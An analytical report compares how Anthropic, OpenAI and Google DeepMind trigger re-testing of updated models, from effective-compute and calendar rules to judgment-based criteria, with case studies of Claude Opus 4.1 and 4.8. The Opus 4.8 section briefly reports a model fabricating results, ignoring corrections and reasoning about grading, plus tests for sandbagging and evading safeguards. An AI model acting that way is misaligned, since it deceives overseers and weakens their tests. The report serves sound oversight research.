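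A developer has to estimate the old method's curve by fitting it to smaller models and extrapolating, because measuring how the method performs at four times the compute would require a training run four times the size of the original. The developer also has to choose which text to measure loss on. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets related to the dangers in its policy, such as coding and science. Suppose a model gains 8× in coding and 1.5× in science. With equal weights and averaging on a logarithmic scale, the overall gain is about 3.5×, which is below the trigger even though the coding gain is the one that matters for cyberattacks.

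Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and reserved the right to replace effective compute with a similar measure.

### Why post-training needed a clock

A loss curve describes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, but post-training has other aims. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks can make a model much better at completing them without lowering its loss on ordinary text, and may even raise that loss. A new harness has no effect on loss. A trigger based on loss could have missed much of the improvement between DeepSeek's V3-Base and R1.

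Using scores on realistic tasks instead of loss creates a different problem. Suppose no pre-trained model on the baseline curve completes any of 50 simulated cyberattacks, but post-training produces a model that completes ten. The gain is large, but the curve is flat at zero, so no multiple of pre-training compute corresponds to it.

Anthropic's definition of effective compute narrowed over time. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) described it as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements to "pretraining or fine-tuning techniques". Better fine-tuning therefore counted in principle, but the policy suggested tracking effective compute by loss on a test set, which would have missed most of the gain from fine-tuning. By version 2.2, Anthropic defined the gain in effective compute as an improvement "from a pretrained model". It tracked later improvements, a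 broad category that included better prompts and harnesses, in calendar months because it had no metric for them.

Elapsed time is only a crude proxy for capability, but an outsider can check it by comparing two dates, without seeing any test results. A calendar rule also covers improvements that nobody at the company has measured, including ones that outsiders discover after release. Its weakness is that capabilities may not improve at a steady rate. A single successful month of reinforcement learning may improve a model more than the previous five months did.

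### The first numerical rules

Anthropic published the first of these rules in September 2023. It committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4× increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It suggested that more dangerous models might need testing after every 2× increase.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, called for the most closely spaced tests. OpenAI planned to test as often as necessary "to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. It did not define effective compute or set a calendar interval for tests, though its Preparedness team had to report on risks every month. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's shorter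 public summary, which mentions 2× increases "during training runs". The full framework also covers the time before and after training, so a large gain from later fine-tuning should also have led to new tests.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, which says the company is "aiming to" test its models for every 6× increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. That is a weaker promise than Anthropic's, and the company did not expect to have the framework in place until early 2025. It is unclear whether "3 months of fine-tuning progress" means three calendar months or as much improvement as three months usually bring.

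The three multiples are easier to compare when converted into time. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024, and that better algorithms added another 2.8-fold a year. Together, these increase effective compute nearly 12-fold a year, before counting any gains from post-training. The last two columns below apply that rate and the illustrative scaling law.

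| Developer | Effective compute trigger | Calendar trigger | Fall in loss at the trigger | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2× | None | 3.4% | About 3½ months |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4× | 3 months | 6.7% | About 7 months |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 8.6% | About 9 months |

At that average pace, the calendar trigger would usually have come first for both companies that had one. But pre-training compute grows in jumps. A company may spend a year refining one model and then start a run that uses ten times as much compute, passing a 4× threshold before the run is half finished. Anthropic therefore committed to testing during training, which is difficult because an unfinished model has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. Anthropic planned to fine-tune partly trained checkpoints before testing them and said it would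 need to learn how to do this well.

### How much headroom an interval needs

Even with regular testing, a model can become dangerous between tests. For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute, and a developer tests it at 30 units and finds it safe. If the next test is due after a 4× gain, it will happen at 120 units, when the model is already dangerous. Had the first test been at 20 units, the next would be due at 80, before the model becomes dangerous. Testing after every 4× gain is safe only if the model would need more than a 4× gain from its last test to become dangerous.

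A developer can secure this headroom by designing tests that give an early warning. In its first policy, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6×, meaning that its tests should give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger line. In the example, the warning would come at 100/6, or about 17 units. A model that narrowly passed would reach about 67 units by the next test, still a factor of 1.5 below the danger line. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue safely while the tests ran.

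Google DeepMind set its minimum buffer equal to its testing interval. It wanted warning tests that it was confident a model would trigger before coming within 6× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous capability. In the worst case, a model that narrowly avoided triggering them would reach that capability just as the next test was due. This would leave no time for the weeks that testing takes, unless the company paused training or its tests happened to be more cautious than required.

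Post-training also uses up headroom. Version 2.2 contains an informal estimate that post-training had been multiplying effective compute by about 3 a year, or 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Anthropic's original buffer could absorb a 4× gain from pre-training combined with three months of post-training (4 × 1.3 is about 5.3), but not the same gain combined with six months (4 × 1.7 is about 6.9). In that second case, the model in the example would reach roughly 115 units before either trigger required another test.

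Anthropic moved from three months to six in October 2024. In the same revision, it removed the 6× buffer instead of enlarging it. Anthropic explained in the changelog that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require". This is a fair technical point. A developer can estimate how far a new model's loss has fallen, but to know that a model is 6× below the ability to help build a biological weapon, it would need to know how that ability grows with compute at a level no model has reached. The first policy already required the same uncertain estimate, because it let Anthropic write new tests and resume training if it concluded after an alarm that the test was too cautious, leaving a buffer of more than 6×.

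A long interval between tests is still dangerous even if nobody can measure the headroom. In place of the fixed buffer, Anthropic required an argument that a model was unlikely to reach any danger threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and informal forecasts of how much the model's results would improve before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than 4×. These measures could have produced more than 6× of headroom in some cases and less in others, and outsiders would have had no figure to check.

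### Section 3.1 of Anthropic's policy

The October 2024 revision also divided testing into two stages, which version 2.2 kept. A "preliminary assessment" served as the screening test, and a "comprehensive assessment" was the full assessment. Under section 3.1, Anthropic would run the second only if the first showed that a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

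- The model performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic defined as a gain of 4× or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of eliciting capabilities had accumulated, measured in calendar time.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment when neither condition applied. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary".

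The best feature of this text is that it compares a model with the last fully assessed one, so small updates add up. The section applied to existing models as well as new ones, so a model could need reassessment after six months even if its weights hadn't changed. This makes sense if people have found better ways to use the model in that time.

Other parts are looser. The first condition concerns performance on automated tests, but its 4× threshold comes from a measure that Anthropic planned to track during pre-training. Section 3.1 doesn't explain how to convert that threshold into test scores, so for a post-trained update, someone had to decide what a 4× gain would look like on a virology test or a hacking challenge. The two conditions are also separate, so a model with a 3.9× gain and five and a half months of new post-training met neither. Combining the two kinds of progress would have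 required a common metric, which Anthropic did not have.

Anthropic said it lengthened the calendar interval because testing every three months had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and improving methodologies". In its announcement of the revision, the company also said that in the first year it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, used the extra days to improve the tests, and judged the added risk minimal. It also found that some evaluations had lacked standard elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A company that tests four times a year with weak elicitation may well learn less than one that tests twice a year with proper elicitation.

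The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new schedule is weaker than the original and that the word "routinely" is the only indication of how often Anthropic would carry out the preliminary assessment. It argues that a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months would have been better. The objection is correct about the text but has limited practical importance, because checking whether six months have passed requires no testing. The time allowed for the tests themselves causes a larger delay. Anthropic wrote that it should "ideally" finish them and decide on the result within about a month of reaching a trigger, so about seven months could separate one completed assessment from the next, or more if the work overran.

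Readers who commented on the announcement were more worried about what would happen after the tests. One argued that the revised policy replaced predefined alarms with the judgment of executives who had strong incentives to release models. After another reader pointed out that the original policy had not fully specified its tests either, the critic withdrew part of the argument but still thought the conditions had become more subjective. Anthropic defended the change by saying that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Little of this dispute concerned the retesting triggers. After 2024, Anthropic still used numerical thresholds to decide when to test a model, but it relied much more on judgment to decide from the results how close the model was to being dangerous.

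### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied section 3.1 in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1. The baseline was Claude Opus 4, which had undergone a full assessment for its release in May. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) concluded that the update met neither condition and therefore required no new dangerous capability tests under the policy.

An outsider can roughly check the calendar condition, since May to August is well short of six months. Under the three-month interval of 2023, a new round of tests would have been due around the time of the release. The compute condition can't be checked from the addendum, because Anthropic published no effective compute figure for either model.

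Anthropic nevertheless ran automated tests voluntarily to track progress and check its assumptions. It left out all tests that needed human participants, including uplift trials and expert red-teaming, and did not ask government testers to examine the model before release. It also gave low priority to tests on which earlier models had scored near the maximum. The table shows some of the results.

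| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Laboratory protocol questions | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Best speed-up of low-level AI code | 72.65× | 58.47× |
| Best score on a text-based reinforcement learning task | 0.625 | 0.425 |
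| Basic tests passed when writing a compiler | 64.4% | 74.4% |

The results support Anthropic's description of the update as incremental. Opus 4.1 was a little better at software problems and hacking, worse at one virology task, and clearly worse at two of the AI research tasks. Much of this variation is probably noise. The creative biology scores have margins of error of 0.09, nine times the difference between the models. A hacking challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts. On the software problems, Opus 4.1 remained below Anthropic's threshold of 50%. It improved slightly on two of six computational biology tasks, and on four of the six it stayed below the level that would have concerned Anthropic.

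Anthropic has not published a curve that links training compute to the number of hacking challenges a model solves, so nobody outside the company can tell whether solving two more challenges reflects a 1.2× or a 3× gain in effective compute. The conclusion that Opus 4.1 fell below 4× may well be correct, but it rests on the judgment that a model with such similar scores could not plausibly be that much stronger.

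The voluntary tests also led Anthropic to an error in the baseline. One of them measures whether a model can help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. While preparing the addendum, Anthropic found that the Claude 4 system card had reported incorrect scores on two of that test's five criteria, and it published corrected figures for all the models. A trigger that compares each update with the last full assessment depends on that assessment being right. If Anthropic had done only what section 3.1 required, it would have had less reason to recheck those scores.

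### Six months at a faster pace

A calendar trigger allows more change when AI progresses faster. One common measure of progress is the task horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over an interval of t months it grows by a factor of:

2^(t/d)

Suppose that horizons double every four months. In six months they would grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If a model could handle two-hour tasks at its last full assessment, its successor could handle tasks of more than five and a half hours before the six-month limit required another assessment. A three-month interval would have limited the growth to a factor of about 1.7. If Anthropic began the next assessment after six months and took the month it allowed for testing and reaching a decision, the factor over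 those seven months would be 3.4.

In Version 2.2, Anthropic treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint, after which it would start testing whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, models could move from the bottom of that range to well past its middle between two scheduled assessments.

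This calculation probably overstates the change in any one product. Horizons for the industry's best models rise partly because companies pre-train new ones, and a large enough pre-training gain would have met Anthropic's 4× condition before six months had passed. The six-month condition was therefore needed mainly for post-training gains. By Anthropic's informal 2024 estimate of 3× a year, six months of post-training added only 1.7× in effective compute, well below 4×. But if post-training has since become responsible for a larger share of progress, models could improve more in six months before they had to be tested again.

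A company could shorten the interval between tests as progress speeds up. If horizons doubled every year, testing every six months would limit growth between tests to 1.4-fold. If they doubled every four months, the same limit would require testing every two months. Anthropic had already found three months too short for good work, and human uplift trials take just as long to run when models improve faster. A developer could run automated tests every two months and more demanding ones twice a year, but the automated tests would then have to be good enough to detect when the others were needed sooner.

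### The end of Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic dropped both triggers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Anthropic describes this version, which is built around Risk Reports, as "a comprehensive rewrite". It omits the section on capability assessment that contained the 4× and six-month conditions, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, does not restore it.

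The new policy still has a calendar interval, but it now sets how often Anthropic must explain its view of the risks, rather than the longest time that can pass before a full assessment is due. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Each report covers all the models that Anthropic has released to the public, along with any internal models that it thinks could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic may be able to base these reports partly on earlier test results.

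OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also replaced the documents that contained the other two early rules. OpenAI's current framework relies on judgment for incremental updates, instead of the beta's 2× threshold. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, about when it had hoped to have version 1.0 fully in place, and reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

Some numerical rules remain elsewhere, such as the six-month interval in the EU's Code of Practice and Magic's programming benchmark score, but neither depends on effective compute. A regulator can read a date or a benchmark score directly, but to check a claimed 3.9× gain in effective compute, it would need the developer's scaling law, its choice of test data and the confidential training runs behind both.

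## Judged capability gains as the trigger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer use multiples of effective compute to decide which updates to examine again. Their current policies rely on each company's own judgment, expressed in words such as "significantly" and "material". The wording is similar, but each company compares an update with something different, and only Google DeepMind's rule leads directly to a full assessment.

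### Anthropic's trigger for publication

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing an extra analysis whenever it released a model that it judged "significantly more capable than any of the models" in its latest Risk Report. The analysis had to explain how the new model affected that report. Anthropic also had to produce a similar analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

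Version 3.3 changed the baseline in May 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, kept the same wording. Anthropic must now publish an individual analysis if it determines that a public model is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" from chemical and biological weapons, automated research and development, and high-stakes misalignment (a model sabotaging work where people rely on it heavily). The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or any other public document.

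The baseline can therefore move between Risk Reports. Suppose a Risk Report in January covers model A, and Anthropic then releases B in February and C in March, each somewhat stronger than the last. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to compare C with A, so the two gains counted together. Under version 3.4, it can compare C with B if B's system card analysed the relevant risks. This is a milder form of the old problem of successive 8% gains, because B joins the baseline only after Anthropic has published something about its risks. The protection this gives depends on the quality of the analysis of B, and a few paragraphs concluding that B was not much stronger than A might be enough for B to join the baseline.

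The list of three risks ends with "or". Read literally, the clause adds a model to the baseline even if Anthropic has publicly analysed only one of them. Anthropic's recent system cards have covered more than one, so the flaw is probably only in the drafting. The list also omits cyberattacks. Anthropic tests for them and publishes results, but this clause would not clearly require an analysis of a model whose only large gain was in hacking.

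The trigger for internal models has become narrower. Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed. Version 3.0 also counted chemical and biological risks. Dropping them makes some sense, since a company's own staff are less likely than strangers to want help with a weapon. But the 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the day its staff start using the model. A firmer condition requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

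At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination about an individual model after specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment, according to the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. A full Risk Report also needs the chief executive's approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally see the report only after those two have approved it. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

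All this triggers publication, not testing. The closest thing to a testing duty is the requirement that a Risk Report include capability and alignment evaluations for each model it covers. As a report covers every publicly deployed model, each should have some results behind it, although Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group. Since version 3.4, a report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases an update the day after that cut-off and publishes its next report six months after the first, the update will have been available for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it.

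### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI compares an updated model with danger thresholds rather than with an earlier model. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report. That report describes the protections around a model and the evidence that they work. Each type of danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the Critical threshold could create a new route.

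The framework illustrates this test with examples, two of which concern updates:

- "Any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" counts if it makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.
- "Incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" also count.

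The first example is better because it covers updates that don't change the weights. A powerful new harness would presumably count as a significant new feature. Anthropic's clause has no equivalent.

The word "unexpectedly" in the second example is a strange choice because, read literally, it excludes the updates most likely to matter. If OpenAI spends three months training a model to find software vulnerabilities, the company will expect the model to become much better at it. The general test would probably still cover such an update, since the examples only illustrate it.

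A footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores with less precise weights to save memory). If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. This assumption is safe for quantizing, which seldom makes a model more capable, but less safe for fine-tuning, which companies often use to teach a model new skills. It is also unclear whether "safety measures" includes tests.

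Because the thresholds are fixed, the size of a gain matters less than the model's starting capability. A small improvement can bring a model within reach of High and trigger the rule. But once OpenAI has safeguards in place for a High model, an updated model could be far better at hacking than its predecessor without meeting the general test, as long as it had no plausible chance of reaching Critical. Safeguards that suit a model just above High may be too weak for one just below Critical. OpenAI limits this problem by covering every frontier model it plans to release externally, whatever its expected capability.

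If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides. Its chair makes the group's final decisions, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the members, makes the final decisions about deployment and can act without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, which it was still developing. It did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, an approach that OpenAI describes in its Frontier Governance Framework as a deliberate practice. The case shows that a company can use its discretion to be stricter than a test score would require.

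The framework was out of date, however. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, cited Astra and the Hugging Face breach as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The company does not appear to have announced a new trigger for testing updated models alongside these measures. Under version 2, an unreleased model needs tests if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk during development, or if the model is an agent that substantially advances the frontier.

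### OpenAI's version of the EU rule

OpenAI has a second set of triggers in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which explains how it complies with the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. For models under the AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting those risks. This follows the Code closely.

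OpenAI's six-monthly review follows the Code less closely. OpenAI will skip an updated report if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exemption doesn't include the word "materially", and it also requires that the model's tendencies and affordances have not changed. Giving a model new tools without changing its weights might therefore not require a report under OpenAI's wording, although it would under the Code. OpenAI also promises only to "determine whether to update" the report every six months.

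The published document is a summary, and the full framework that the AI Office receives may be stricter. But outsiders can check OpenAI only against the public version.

### Google DeepMind's two conditions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the most detailed procedure of the three. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company carries out what it calls a critical capability assessment, its version of a full assessment. A later version of the model needs another one if it meets both of these conditions:

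1. It has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
2. Google DeepMind believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The framework calls such a change a "substantial modification", a phrase from EU and California law, and its second condition resembles the test in the Code of Practice. The company can therefore use one document for both its own policy and its legal duties. Like the European Commission, Google DeepMind counts all versions that derive mainly from one foundational training run as the same model, but it still commits to testing new versions.

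To check the first condition, staff run a screening test when a round of post-training ends. They look at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and compare the model with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. This comparison includes the combined effect of all the small updates made since that checkpoint. To check the second condition, staff may run lightweight versions of the dangerous capability tests to confirm that the model remains below the danger thresholds.

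Making those lightweight tests optional is a weakness, because general benchmarks may not register a narrow improvement, such as a better understanding of how to grow a particular virus. The usual timing also suits training better than other kinds of update. A new harness on unchanged weights involves no post-training run, so nothing in the procedure clearly prompts a new screening test. Google DeepMind partly makes up for this by giving a model tools and extra inference compute in the original assessment, to anticipate the systems people are likely to build with it.

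The company now uses alert thresholds in a role similar to that of the old 6× buffer. It sets one below each "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. This should give a warning if a model might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold. It may also move the threshold after an alert, if it concludes that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but the framework doesn't specify how far from the critical level the model must be.

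Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark a risk of "significant" rather than "severe" harm. There are two so far:

- The first covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- The second covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use details of its own situation.

Because these levels are lower, a capability gain from an update can call the case for a model's safety into question before severe harm is plausible. Once a model reaches the second level, Google DeepMind will also periodically reassess the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk uses inside Google, even if nobody has updated the model. The framework doesn't say how often.

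*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI writing in a personal capacity, describes the tracked levels as good practice. But it points out that the tracked level for weapons differs from the critical one only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework does not distinguish in practice. It also describes the definition for stealth as vague, with no clear indication of which tests would show that a model had reached that level. Both problems make it hard for people outside the company to tell whether an update has reached a new level.

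### One update under three rules

The table compares the main trigger in each company's own policy.

| | What the company compares an update with | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | The Responsible Scaling Officer | A published analysis |
| OpenAI | Danger thresholds and existing Safeguards Reports | The Safety Advisory Group if coverage is unclear; leadership on deployment | Automated tests, then expert tests if the group asks for them |
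| Google DeepMind | The last checkpoint that had a full assessment | Not specified | A full assessment |

Suppose each company fine-tunes a mid-sized model on laboratory protocols for pharmaceutical customers. The model's general benchmark scores barely change, but it becomes much better at solving problems in virology experiments. Each company's flagship model is still stronger overall.

Anthropic would probably not have to do a separate analysis of the model, because it has already analysed the flagship, which is more capable. The policy does not define "more capable" as more capable in any area relevant to the listed risks, though a critic could argue that the term should mean this. If the model was public, it would appear in the next Risk Report.

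OpenAI would have to test the model if the fine-tuning gave it a plausible chance of reaching High in biology and no existing Safeguards Report covered that risk. The footnote on fine-tuned models would give the company little basis for skipping the test, because training a model on virology is a reason to expect it to improve at virology.

Whether Google DeepMind would test the model again would depend on how thoroughly staff screened it. General benchmarks alone would show little change, but a short virology test would reveal the improvement. The company can also choose whether to screen a model that is not at the frontier. The same update could therefore require dangerous capability tests at one company, a paragraph in a later report at another, and possibly nothing at the third.

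### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic applied its new rule to Claude Opus 4.8, which it released on 28 May 2026, two days after version 3.3 took effect. Opus 4.8 was an upgrade of Claude Opus 4.7 and outperformed it on nearly all of Anthropic's capability evaluations. But the relevant comparison was with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose risks Anthropic had already analysed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview overall and did not advance the company's capability frontier.

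On that finding, the policy did not require an individual analysis. The system card notes that Anthropic may publish one voluntarily, and the company did so, with sections on how Opus 4.8 affected its most recent Risk Report. It also ran a wide range of tests:

- For biological weapons, it ran automated evaluations for both of its risk thresholds. Those for the higher threshold included designing RNA sequences and predicting how well modified viral shells would package genetic material.
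- For AI research, it assessed the model's autonomy and documented cases in which the model fell short of human researchers, for instance by fabricating results or ignoring corrections.
- For cyberattacks, it used four sets of tests, including one on exploiting the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of them but remained well behind Mythos Preview.
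- For misalignment, it looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on dangerous capability tests and measured its ability to evade safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested the model.

If Anthropic had stopped testing after comparing Opus 4.8's capabilities with those of Mythos Preview, it would have missed two of its findings. In some tasks where it acted as an agent, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, though Anthropic's safeguards closed most of that gap in practice. Opus 4.8 also showed signs of reasoning about how its answers would be graded. This had only modest effects on its behaviour but could make future tests less reliable.

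The comparison also left out a difference in access. Anthropic put Opus 4.8 on general sale and called it its most capable general-access model to date. The stronger Mythos Preview was not generally available. Giving many more people access to a weaker model can raise the overall risk, but the trigger depends only on capability. Anthropic recognised this and added to its analysis two risks that general access made relevant: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions within major governments. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Under the policy's wording, Anthropic could have left this work until the next Risk Report.

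Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the stronger Opus 5.5 followed the same pattern. Such comparisons work best when the stronger model has had a thorough assessment and the two models have similar users.

Anthropic gives another reason for testing less. If a model has passed a capability threshold but Anthropic already has the right safeguards in place, the system card may contain less detail on whether the model really passed it. This is a sensible use of effort, but it makes the case for safety depend more on the safeguards, so an update that weakens a filter can matter more than one that improves the model.

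### Why the companies chose judgment

The numerical rules captured gains from pre-training but missed much of the improvement that came afterward. OpenAI gave a related reason for revising its framework in 2025: advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so the company was releasing better models more often. With a trigger based on compute, OpenAI would have run fewer tests for each gain in capability as those gains came to require less compute. Someone judging the whole model can also consider a new harness or a virology dataset.

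Fixed rules also took up time that the companies thought they could use better. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the original policy and concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking its compliance. These aims conflict somewhat, because compliance with a flexible commitment is harder to track.

Judgment can also lead a company to do more than its rule requires. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 despite its finding. This was a good way to handle the uncertainty, because the extra work did not depend on that finding.

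### What outsiders can no longer check

The main objection to these rules is that outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken one. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 was minor but clearly a lapse, because the policy set a fixed interval. In the review that reported the delay, Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6× buffer the policy required. A similar admission seems unlikely under a rule that covers models judged "significantly more capable".

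The wording of the new rules makes this worse, because each duty depends on the company's own judgment. Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model that "we determine" is significantly more capable. Google DeepMind must reassess a version if "we believe" that its new capabilities could undermine the case for its safety. A company that reaches the wrong conclusion in good faith has arguably still followed its policy. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but a regulator enforcing it would still have to show that the company did not hold the view it claimed, or that it never considered the question.

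Outside reviewers have a limited role. Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that the Responsible Scaling Officer never made a determination about an update, but would not have to consider whether a determination was right. Anthropic requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Google DeepMind makes no comparable commitment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework's short governance section for not specifying who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal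 teams disagree.

Outsiders also had to trust Anthropic's judgment under the old rules, for example on Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic is more transparent in one respect in the Opus 4.8 system card, where it names the stronger model it used for comparison and publishes results that readers can examine.

The loss of a maximum time between tests is more serious. Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months and OpenAI's reviews every six months, but these are deadlines for documents, not for new tests. Google DeepMind's framework sets no fixed interval for reassessing a model after its release.

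## How much a small update can change a model's capabilities

The case for replacing the numerical rules with judgment depends partly on how much an update that uses little compute can change a model's capabilities. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of update, and the gains range from almost nothing to an improvement that would once have required many times the training compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

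Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the "compute-equivalent gain" to compare improvements made after pre-training. It resembles effective compute, but it applies to one technique on one benchmark. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
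2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one experiment, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a fine-tuned copy, called a verifier, picked the most promising one. Together they beat the largest version of GPT-3 working without a verifier. The largest version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute as writing a single solution.

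The table gives a selection of the estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | About 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
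| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Agent harness with search and memory | More than 10 in programming | None | About 80× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific texts | About 5 in science, more than 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, but none of those with a compute estimate used more than about 10% of the original training compute. An outsider could apply any of them and stay far below the EU's one-third threshold.

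More pre-training helps with most tasks, while many of these techniques help with only a few, so these results don't show that each technique was equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute overall. For example, the model that learned to use tools didn't get noticeably better at translation, even though it had access to a translator.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well. Some of the large models were also trained on too little data for their size, which made the smaller, improved models look better. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was smaller with data from newer models. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve, they estimated a gain of 1,200,000 in maths for one combination of techniques, and they concede that some such figures look implausible.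 A huge gain may just mean that extra pre-training does little for that particular benchmark.

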